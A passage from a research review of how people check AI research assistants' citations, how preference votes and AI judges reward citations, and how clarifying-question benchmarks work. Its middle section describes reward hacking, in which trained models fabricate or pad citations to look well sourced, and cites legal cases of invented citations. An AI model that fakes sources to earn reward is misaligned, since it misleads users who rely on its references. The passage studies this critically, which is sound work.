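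Many of these clicks probably had nothing to do with checking, since people who search a newspaper's website usually want to read its articles. The figure can also include readers who found a cited article through the ordinary results, because the researchers counted any article that an AI answer had already cited in the same session. Readers with AI answers went straight to an article after 46% of searches, compared with 53% for readers without them.

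Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied ChatGPT use from October 2024 to July 2025 using desktop browsing records from US households. Of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, 5.4% led to a visit to an outside website. The rate was 12.9% when the household was mostly browsing academic research sites around the same time, and 13.6% when it was mostly browsing sites for software developers.

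ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web, so some of these sessions offered no sources to open. If only a third of the sessions had included a search, and all the visits came from those, the visit rate for sessions with a search would be about 16%. Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it. Much of that figure could reflect light use, since the average household had only about seven sessions in ten months. If every session had a 5.4% chance of leading to a visit, about two-thirds of households with seven sessions would have no visits by chance.

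People may check more as they get used to a research assistant. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports in which each citation opens a card with an excerpt from the cited paper. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10% would rise to 12.7%. Haddad and colleagues think users discover over time that they can verify claims this way. More careful users may also be more likely to return, which could explain part of the increase.

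The typical session with this tool lasted eight minutes, and the tool usually took about two minutes to write a report. Few users can have checked a whole report in the remaining time. But about half of users went back to an earlier report, usually several hours later, and may have done some of their checking then.

### Checking in experiments

People open few sources even when their task is to judge whether an answer is accurate. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates this task with nine AI systems. Hover and click rates for the references were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Students often accepted an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen3, whose references had the lowest accuracy scores.

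Twelve students are too few to compare the systems or to say much about people in general. Students can also check a fair amount despite a low click rate if each answer has many references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked on 12% of them, they opened about one per answer. Opening one link is a sensible spot check for an everyday question, although students learn little from it about the other eight or nine.

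Participants in the larger experiments also did little checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, they hovered over a citation in about 10% of the answers with citations. Judging from the accuracy figures in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a source for about a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources.

### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people check a chatbot's answers however they liked. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil. Each question came with the chatbot's answer and working links to sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could send the chatbot messages, press a button for Google results, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension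 recorded the pages they visited.

People visited at least one page other than an AI tool for about 55% of the questions. But 82 people did so for all six questions and 63 for none, so only 54 checked some answers this way and not others. However, when the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions.

The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited, or about 20 visits for nearly 1,200 answers. Many participants were willing to check an answer, but they ran their own searches instead, so the citations did very little to help them. They may have wanted evidence that the chatbot hadn't chosen, or they may just have found the search button more convenient.

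The 55% is probably higher than the rate in everyday life. It seems to include people who only looked at Google's list of results, which took one click. Participants also had to install the tracking extension, and most people who started the survey dropped out at that point. Those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious or checked more because they knew the researchers were recording it.

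Participants were no more likely to look at outside pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They looked more often if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief also made them more likely to reject its correct answers. Under the checking model, people should check more when they think an error is more likely. These participants did, but they were poor at guessing which answers were wrong.

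People who knew more about AI terms such as "hallucination" didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helps people evaluate what they find.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people looked at outside pages, and people with more trust were less likely to look. This fits the theory that trusting a source means not checking it. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, when people who had checked the answers had probably found mistakes in them. Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking rather than its cause.

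### Does a second AI help?

People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, while those who visited more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with another AI could be a good strategy, but their more detailed results give little support for this.

In this study, people who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The heavier users may just have been better at this kind of task. Using other AI tools clearly predicted accuracy only when the chatbot was right, so there is no good evidence that it helped people catch the chatbot's mistakes.

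Yazan and colleagues suggest that web search didn't help because people became anchored to the chatbot's answer and stopped searching once they found a page that agreed with it. They didn't test this, and their choice of questions could explain the result more simply. They picked questions on which sources disagree, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake. For the question about plants, the correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia article also ranked above Colombia.

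Some of the answers the researchers counted as correct were debatable too. They accepted only 2009, when France recognised internet access as a basic human right, but a careful reader could easily have chosen 2000, when Estonia gave people a legal basis for internet access.

These results show that checking with a web search can fail when the same mistake is common on the web. An AI tool that searches the same pages could fail in the same way. The results don't show that web search is generally useless for checking, since it helped in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where nearly all the search results contained a correct answer.

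### Habit or distrust?

Trust and double-checking had almost no correlation in Pyae's survey, and Pyae concludes from this that people check chatbots out of routine rather than distrust. One participant wrote that they usually trust the response when they have given the chatbot all the necessary data, but always check it anyway. When Pyae asked participants which outputs they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 52% chose numbers. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

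Browsing records from Yazan and colleagues' experiment also suggest that checking is largely a habit. Most participants looked at outside pages either for every question or for none, and a third of all participants never looked. Trust was also related to checking in that experiment, which conflicts with Pyae's result.

The two studies' results may conflict partly because "double-check" can mean several things. In the experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites or AI tools, but more likely to message the chatbot that had given the answer. Someone who asks the same chatbot whether it is sure could truthfully say that they double-check. Asking it again is a weak test, since the chatbot may repeat its mistake.

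Pyae's result is also less firm than it appears. Without five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation between trust and checking changes from 0.01 to −0.12. This is still not statistically significant, but is in the direction we would expect from the experiment.

The table shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers count. Its rates don't all have the same denominator, so they can be compared only roughly.

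| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a link cited in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening one of the chatbot's own links | At most about 2% of answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Visiting any outside site from ChatGPT | 5.4% of sessions |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | About 10% of answers |
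| Lee and colleagues | Opening a cited article next | 14.3% of searches |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source for a wrong answer | About 25% of answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any page other than an AI tool | About 55% of questions |
| Pyae | Saying that they double-check before acting | 67% of people |

The high and low figures can both be accurate. Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on, while the Google figure covers every search that produced a summary, however trivial. A click rate of 1% therefore doesn't prove that people are careless.

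### When nobody checks in time

Even professionals with a lot at stake sometimes fail to check sources. In 2023, New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The version they used generated references without searching for them. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

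Lawyers have also filed false citations after using tools that can search. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a special master appointed to handle part of the case found that about nine of the 27 legal citations in a brief were wrong. At least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The lawyers had used Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and it isn't clear which produced the false citations. The special master found the brief interesting enough to look up the decisions it cited, and only then discovered the problem.

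A search tool can also find a real page and misread it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A check for broken links would not have caught the mistake, because the story existed, but a reader who opened it might have noticed the joke.

Shao also mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after their trip, and linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct rule. The airline argued that the customer could have read the rule there. The tribunal still held the airline responsible, because customers have no reason to check one part of its website against another. The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but a customer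 could make the same mistake with a modern assistant.

These cases show that unchecked answers and citations can cause harm, but not how often they do. Nobody counts the court filings in which an AI tool's citations were correct, and the false ones become known only if someone checks them. Court cases probably also over-represent invented citations, because a judge or opposing lawyer can quickly establish that a decision doesn't exist. Showing that a real decision doesn't support the claim takes longer, and lawyers can more easily defend that mistake as a difference of interpretation.

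## What votes between AI answers show about citations

People who never open a source may still prefer an answer because it has one. Researchers can look for this in preference votes, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. These votes help rank and train AI systems. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answer people would pick, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If voters favor answers for citations they haven't read, an assistant could learn to make its answers look well sourced even when they aren't.

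### How researchers analyse the votes

Most analyses use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength, s, and estimates the chance that one system's answer beats another's. Researchers can add a feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and γ is the feature's coefficient. One unit of z is usually a standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers. If the systems are equally strong and z is 1, a γ of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning.

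A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, but the feature may not be the reason. An answer with more citations may also be longer or better researched.

### Two sets of voters

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where anyone could ask a question and vote between answers from two unnamed AI search systems. The site collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025, and its users came from 136 countries. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site had 20,832 votes by January 2026.

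Both teams used a language model to label whether citations supported the claims. The table shows their coefficients and the chance of winning that each implies for an answer in an otherwise even contest, assuming one unit is a standard deviation.

| One unit more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
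| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations correlated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting citations did. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two and may be influenced by the mere presence of citations.

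The data support this less firmly than the two coefficients suggest. The labels cover only about 800 conversations, so by a rough calculation each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14. Answers with more irrelevant citations probably did tend to win, but supporting citations could have been considerably more popular than irrelevant ones. The result for contradicting citations is even less certain, because voters may have disliked them too slightly for this sample to detect.

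Answer length is a bigger problem, because the analysis counted pairs of claims and citations, and longer answers usually have more pairs of every kind. Voters liked long answers, and the citation coefficients apparently don't adjust for this. The "irrelevant" citations also included some for claims that a model had inferred from a page and that differed subtly from the page's content. A voter could reasonably have found such claims useful.

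Voters did not obviously favour reliable sources either. They were slightly more likely to choose answers that cited technology sites, blogs, forums or social media, and slightly less likely to choose those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. A separate study, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), found no significant link between users' preferences and the characteristics of the news outlets cited.

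Votes are also a poor guide to factual accuracy. In Search Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 67% of its contests and GPT-4o mini won 29%. But they scored nearly the same, 90.6% and 91.2%, on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Only about a fifth of Search Arena questions were simple and factual, so voters had other reasons to prefer Gemini.

### Why the researchers voted differently

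In SciArena, bad citations counted against an answer about as much as good ones counted in its favour. This result comes from 3,000 votes, so it is more precise than Search Arena's. Answer length can't easily explain it. SciArena voters also preferred longer answers, and longer answers would tend to have more bad citations as well as more good ones, so length alone would tend to make bad citations appear to count in an answer's favour.

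Expertise is the most obvious explanation, since a researcher may know a cited paper well enough to notice, without opening it, that it doesn't support the claim. SciArena's voters could also look at the sources, but neither study reports how often voters did so. People rarely open sources in everyday use, so SciArena's trained researchers may well have looked more often than Search Arena's public voters.

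The two sites also gave voters different things to compare. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same 30 passages, and the site converted their answers to plain text in a standard format. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so an answer might have more citations because its search was better. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests when it had more search material and 57.6% when it had less, and the version with more material also cited more sources. Votes for that version would therefore have helped make the coefficient for citations positive, even if voters preferred its answers for their content.

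Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the penalty could come mainly from the contradicting ones. If so, the two sets of voters would disagree less than the table suggests. Since the voters, questions, searches and labels all differed, the comparison can't show how much expertise mattered.

### More variety, less repetition

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 votes from SciArena with stricter controls. They accounted for length, how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, and which models wrote the answers. They also separated the number of citations from their variety.

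The measure of variety is entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Eight citations to eight different papers score 3. If five of the eight go to one paper and the other three each go to a different paper, the score is about 1.5.

An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win a vote if its citations were one standard deviation more varied than the competing answer's, but 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations. The effect of variety is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 points), while the effect of number is clearer.

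The 3.5-point penalty applies to an answer that has more citations but no more variety, so it doesn't mean that researchers wanted fewer sources. An answer that cites four papers twice each, for example, has the same entropy as one that cites them once each. The voters seem to have disliked repeated citations, which add clutter but no new evidence.

The distinction also explains how Zhao and colleagues could find a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in votes from the same site. They didn't separate number from variety, and an answer with more citations usually cites more papers. Whether the effect is positive or negative can therefore depend on what else the analysis holds constant, which is another reason to be cautious about Search Arena's 0.209.

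Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 votes from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. Annotators with doctoral-level training compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while more citations lowered it by 6.5, though the second effect only just reached significance. These annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can see without opening any source.

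### AI judges see only the surface

Human votes on long answers are expensive, so developers often have a language model vote instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges, which could read the citations but not open the sources. One of them, Skywork, was built as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning in SciArena changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. Effects in brackets were not statistically significant.

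| Judge | Variety of citations | Number of citations | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four AI judges favoured variety more than people did. Part of the reason may be that human votes are less consistent, which shrinks every effect in the first row. Relative to content, Gemma and Qwen gave variety slightly less weight than people did. In ResearchQA, people favoured variety more than Llama or Gemma did, and none of the AI judges clearly penalised mismatched reference lists.

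Hou and colleagues also tampered with the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the AI judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Wrong years in the past also reduced it more than years in the future, although a future date is an obvious mistake. The judges reacted to the changes, but not in proportion to how serious the faults were.

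Another possible fault is "authority bias", which *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes as giving an answer too much credit for its references, even if they are irrelevant or fabricated. An AI judge that can't open sources has little protection against this bias if the references look normal.

Stronger models don't necessarily vote as experts do. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on 2,000 votes from SciArena. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human voter 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate sample, two human experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still need to open the sources to tell whether a plausible citation was sound.

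### What an assistant could learn from the votes

If a developer trained an assistant on votes like those in Search Arena, an irrelevant citation would earn nearly as much reward as a supporting one and be much easier to find. Training would therefore do little to teach the assistant to look for pages that contain its claims. Votes like SciArena's would lower the reward for irrelevant or contradicting citations, so the choice of voters matters a great deal.

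Training on these votes could give an assistant an incentive to add citations even if citations didn't influence voters. A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes. If well-researched answers win on their content and also have more links, the reward model may learn to give points for links. The assistant could then earn those points by adding links without doing the research. The Search Arena coefficients could therefore be a useful warning about what a model might learn, even if they are a bad measure of what voters want.

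Preference training can change which sentences a model thinks need citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People most often chose medical claims. Training on these choices raised agreement with people by 9% to 12% relative to the starting level in three of five models, and slightly lowered it in the other two. The models only had to pick a sentence, not find a source for it.

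*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole argument. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi compared openly available models at successive stages of training. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They train it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and usually finish with another round.

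Models without a search tool answered 900 questions about law, medicine and other research. A third of the questions had no real source to cite. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the trained models. The share fell in three base models, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything, while a fourth base model behaved like the trained models.

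The timing only partly fits the idea that preferences cause fabricated citations. After training on example answers, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high as in the base models. This was the largest jump, and it came before any preference training, so preferences could not have caused it. The odds were about 17 times as high as in the base models after the preference stage and did not rise further. The average number of citations per answer also rose by 53% to 75% during that stage, as we would expect if it rewarded citing more.

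Naboulsi also built a simple judge that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It rated a trained model's answer above a base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of citations. This shows that the number of citations accounted for the judge's preference. The result is weaker evidence that a real reward model would behave the same way, because half the judge's training examples came from trained models, and learning from their labels could itself have produced the preference.

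Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Models that follow instructions well may fabricate citations simply because someone asked for them and the models couldn't look any up. The study also didn't change the reward during training or test any commercial assistant, so it is still an inference that votes have taught a deployed research assistant to look well sourced. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary votes and the other on votes from people who had read the sources, and then audit the citations of both.

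Developers can also directly reward an assistant for citing text that supports its claims. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model compares each claim with the text it cites. The claim scores 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support, and 0 if the text doesn't support it or a needed citation is missing.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on a similar comparison and 40% on structure, so an answer whose citations are well structured but support none of its claims could still score 0.4 out of 1. Under its instructions, a claim also counts as fully supported if the source backs "most" of the information in it. Neither comparison tests whether the source itself is right.

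## Tests of whether clarifying questions improve research reports

Clarifying questions take up the user's time before the research starts, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent a larger loss later. Researchers have built several benchmarks to test this. In nearly all of them, a language model simulates the user, and most measure how well the report fits the request rather than whether it is accurate.

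### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 40% chance that an assistant will misread a request, and a misread report wastes 30 minutes. A question that settles the matter saves 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average, so it is well worth asking if it takes 2 minutes to answer. More generally, a question is worth asking when

p × r × W > c

Here p is the chance that the assistant misreads the request, r is the chance that the clarifying question prevents the misreading, W is the time wasted if the report is based on a misreading, and c is the time it takes to answer the question.

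The first example assumed that a question always settles the matter (r = 1), but many questions don't. If each has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the first saves 4 minutes on average. The chance of a misreading then falls to 27%, so a second question saves 2.7 minutes. A third would save only 1.8 minutes, less than the time it takes.

Someone who does other work while the assistant runs loses less than 30 minutes to a misreading, but someone who acts on the report without noticing the misreading could lose much more.

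According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that carry out long workflows, a question interrupts the user and holds up the work until they reply, and too many questions make them lose confidence in the agent. The delay can matter more than the 2 minutes spent answering. If there is a 20% chance that the user is at lunch and takes an hour to reply, the average wait grows by 12 minutes, which is as much time as the question was going to save. An assistant could avoid most of this delay by starting on its best guess if nobody replies within a few minutes.

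### How much each question helps

Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gained from asking, but not these costs. They took tasks from three benchmarks, covering office work, code repair and the use of software tools, and removed one or two details from the instructions. Agents then attempted the tasks with and without a way to question a simulated user.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts without asking questions, and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 rose from 42% to 74%, but it asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts and gained less than half as much per question as Opus. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 points. In code repair, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and the other three models gained 4 or fewer.

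The large gains on the tool-use tasks are partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that three leading models could do with full instructions, and half of the altered versions were tasks that agents had always failed without the missing detail.

The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. The table shows the effect on the tool-use tasks, where the score is the average share of each task that the agent completed.

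| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

Extra questions helped less as their number grew. Going from 124 to 186 questions added one point for about every nine questions, while going from 186 to 266 added one for every 35. A model that asks whenever it is unsure will therefore ask many questions that are barely worth answering, even if each one sounds reasonable.

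### Blurring a request and trying to recover it

In most benchmarks for research assistants, researchers take a detailed request and remove some of the details. The assistant sees only the vaguer version and asks questions, which a simulated user answers from the full version or other hidden information. The researchers then score the result against the original intent.

In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues built such a test from 518 real queries to Baidu, the Chinese search engine. In one example, someone wants the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI, but the blurred query leaves out Europe and the master's degree. If the assistant asks about the region, the simulated user replies "Europe". If it asks about something that isn't in the full query, such as tuition fees, the user replies "unknown".

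A separate model then rewrites the query using only the blurred version and the answers, so it can't add the master's degree unless it came up in the questioning. The search agent WebDancer runs the new query, and a language model judges how many of the key facts in a reference answer WebDancer found, giving more weight to the important ones.

Without questions, the average score was 19.4 out of 100. One question raised it to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on which of seven models asked it, and three questions raised it to between 26.2 and 28.3. The scores are low partly because the reference answer comes from a single run of WebDancer on the full query. Another run could easily find different facts, so even perfect questions wouldn't raise the score to 100.

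The gain also depends heavily on the judge. With Baidu's own model, ERNIE, as the judge, one question from ERNIE added 4.0 points and one from GPT-5.2 added 7.0. With a GPT or Claude model as the judge, the same questions added 1.6 to 2.4 points. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the ranking stayed the same, but the smaller gains make it less clear that a question is worth the user's time.

Between 60% and 70% of single questions got the answer "unknown". The rate was highest for questions that asked only about location, at 75% to 87%, yet some models asked about location nearly half the time. Real users would probably say "unknown" less often, because someone looking for a university may have a region in mind without having typed it.

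Huang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is getting useful information from the user. GPT-5.2's results don't fit this conclusion well. When it asked three questions instead of one, the share of queries on which it got no new information fell from 62% to 19%, but its score stayed at about 26. The search agent may not have used the extra details well.

### Full research reports

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, ran a similar test on full reports. They shortened the requests in DeepResearch Bench, the 100-task set that also supplied the reports for the largest audit of links, and had seven models write each report with and without asking questions. The models could pause to ask questions once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing. The score combined a report's similarity to a reference report with its coverage of the original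 request.

Asking clarifying questions raised the average score by 6.4 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.8). The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, gained 11 points, while GPT-5.1 gained 3.4. The estimated cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose, from $0.99 to $2.22, but the increase was much smaller for most of the other models.

Reports fitted the request better in 74.4% of cases and worse in 19.9%. Feng and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on what the agent asks and how it uses the answers. But an agent will write two different reports if it runs twice on the same request, so chance probably accounts for some of the better and worse results. Comparing two runs without questions on each request would show how much.

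The timing of the questions also mattered. In a smaller test with 30 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7 without questions. When it could ask at only one stage, it scored 75.8 with a single question during planning, 75.3 with up to three during the research, and 74.3 with questions before writing. It scored highest, at 78.4, when it could ask at every stage, so later questions still helped after one at the start.

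### Questions that come up during the search

Some ambiguities are hard to notice until the search has begun. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduce DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguous points. One question involves a northern city that is among the top three for beer festivals, which is Munich if the ranking is worldwide and Harbin if it covers only China. A model that can't search before it asks, like the one in OpenAI's sample pipeline for developers, has little chance of spotting this ambiguity.

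The best of the 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Five of the models also answered unambiguous versions, and their accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points. The models asked less than one clarifying question per task on average, although each task contained about two ambiguous points. They detected problems most easily when the request included a false detail, because the search then failed or turned up a conflict. When several readings were plausible, they tended to follow one of them.

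Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous points that all nine had reached. The models got past 93.4% of these points when they searched and then asked the user. When they guessed instead of asking, they got past 56.5% after three or fewer searches and 51.9% after more than three.

The benefit of asking is large, but the benchmark's design almost guarantees it, because the researchers kept only ambiguities that one clue from the user could resolve, and the simulated user always had that clue. The difference between the two kinds of guess doesn't show that extra searching made guesses worse, since the models probably searched longer at the points they found harder.

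Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised their average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. But Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%, even though it asked nearly twice as many questions.

DiscoBench has the clearest evidence that clarifying questions can prevent wrong answers, at least those caused by misreading the request, because each of its test questions has one answer that the researchers could verify.

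### Training an assistant to ask

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question the user before handing the request to a research agent. They took 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, removed details from each request, and listed those details along with preferences they inferred from the benchmark's marking scheme, such as whether the user wants trends or a summary of the current state. A language model turned these into branching questions, where each answer determines what makes sense to ask next. Following the branches produced 371 paths and 2,347 turns of dialogue.

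The model then learned by trial and error in two versions of the training. In the first, it saw part of a prepared dialogue and proposed the next question, earning

reward = 2s + f

Here s measures how similar the question is to information the model still needs. The value of f is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more, which discourages long lists. The second version, which produced the final model, added conversations with a simulated user and replaced the similarity reward with a penalty when the model repeated itself, went off topic or merely restated the request. Without these conversations, the model tended to keep asking similar questions even after the user objected.

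The table shows the quality scores of reports on the other 50 tasks.

| Research agent | No questions | Agent's own question module | IntentRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | Not tested | 45.3 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | Not tested | 42.1 |

IntentRL did better than both companies' modules, but the comparison favours it. The "OpenAI" module was GPT-4.1 with a sample prompt from OpenAI's guide for developers, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. IntentRL could also ask questions for up to nine rounds. Nine answers at 2 minutes each would take 18 minutes, more than the 12 minutes at stake in the first example.

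The simulated user also had preferences taken from the marking scheme, so its answers could reveal to the research agent what the judge would look for. A real user's answers would raise the report's score only as far as their preferences matched the scheme.

The lead over the OpenAI module is also hard to reconcile with the detailed scores. The overall score, a weighted combination of four components, rose by 4.6 points, but no component rose by more than 3.2. An overall gain of about 2 to 3 points would fit the components better.

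When Luo and colleagues used the original, detailed requests, reports scored 45.2 without questions and 46.8 with IntentRL. The score without questions is about as high as the best score in the table. So a user who starts with a detailed request may do as well as one who starts with a vague request and answers nine rounds of questions. The questions are most useful to people who don't know which details to include.

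Poor clarifying questions can also make reports worse. On a separate test of how well reports suit individual users, Qwen's own module lowered the score from 5.7 to 4.6, while IntentRL raised it to 6.2.

### Asking the user or consulting memory

An assistant's stored memory of a user may already contain the answer to a question it would otherwise ask. Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, trained a model, G-STEER, to choose at each step between searching that memory, asking the user a question, and stopping to write the final request. The training rewarded the model for covering preferences that mattered to the report and penalized it for each step, with a larger penalty for asking than for searching memory.

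In one example, a user wanted a plan for building a personal brand online. Given the original request, the research agent looked up YouTube, Instagram and American rules on endorsements. After G-STEER added the user's preferences, it looked up image formats and health-content rules on Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform the user preferred.

G-STEER asked an average of 4.1 questions, compared with 12.0 for the strongest earlier method that also rewrote the request, yet it covered slightly more of what mattered to the user (43% versus 41%, weighted by importance). Reports from OpenAI's research agent scored 4.35 for personalization with G-STEER's rewritten request, 4.25 with the earlier method's and 3.70 with the original request. With an open-source agent, the scores were 5.70, 5.53 and 5.05. These differences are small for a test with only 45 cases.

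Memory may not be the main reason for the improvement. In 22 of the 45 cases, the user was new and the model started with no memory of them, yet coverage was higher than the average across all 45. G-STEER seems to have learned to choose better questions, which helps even with a first-time user. An untrained model that could both ask questions and search memory never searched it.

Memory reduces interruptions, but it could also introduce mistakes that a question would have avoided. Someone who once researched Germany for work may want a different country today, and they won't know the assistant has assumed Germany unless it tells them.

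### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulated users answer every question promptly and consistently. They don't misunderstand the question, change their minds after seeing the first results or give up halfway through. They also can't come to trust the assistant more because it consulted them, so these tests can't measure whether being consulted changes how carefully a person reads the report.

In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, two real people answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks, and the average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8. It rose to 78.4 with the simulated user, so the human answers produced about three-quarters as much gain as the simulated ones. That is reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers had arranged for these people to answer. The simulated user also had an advantage because it could consult the reference report.

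The larger omission is accuracy, which the scores for full reports don't directly measure. Yoon and Lee deliberately left out factual reliability because they think it depends mainly on the research agent. That is plausible, but clarification could still affect accuracy. A narrower request could improve it by giving the agent fewer things to look up, or reduce it by leading the agent into a topic with few good sources.

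*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) provides one method for scoring a report's quality and another for scoring its citations. Luo and colleagues used the first to evaluate IntentRL but did not report scores from the second. Running both on the same reports would show whether clarifying questions that improve a report's fit also change how well its sources support it, without requiring a new benchmark.

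### Stating assumptions, covering several readings or showing a plan

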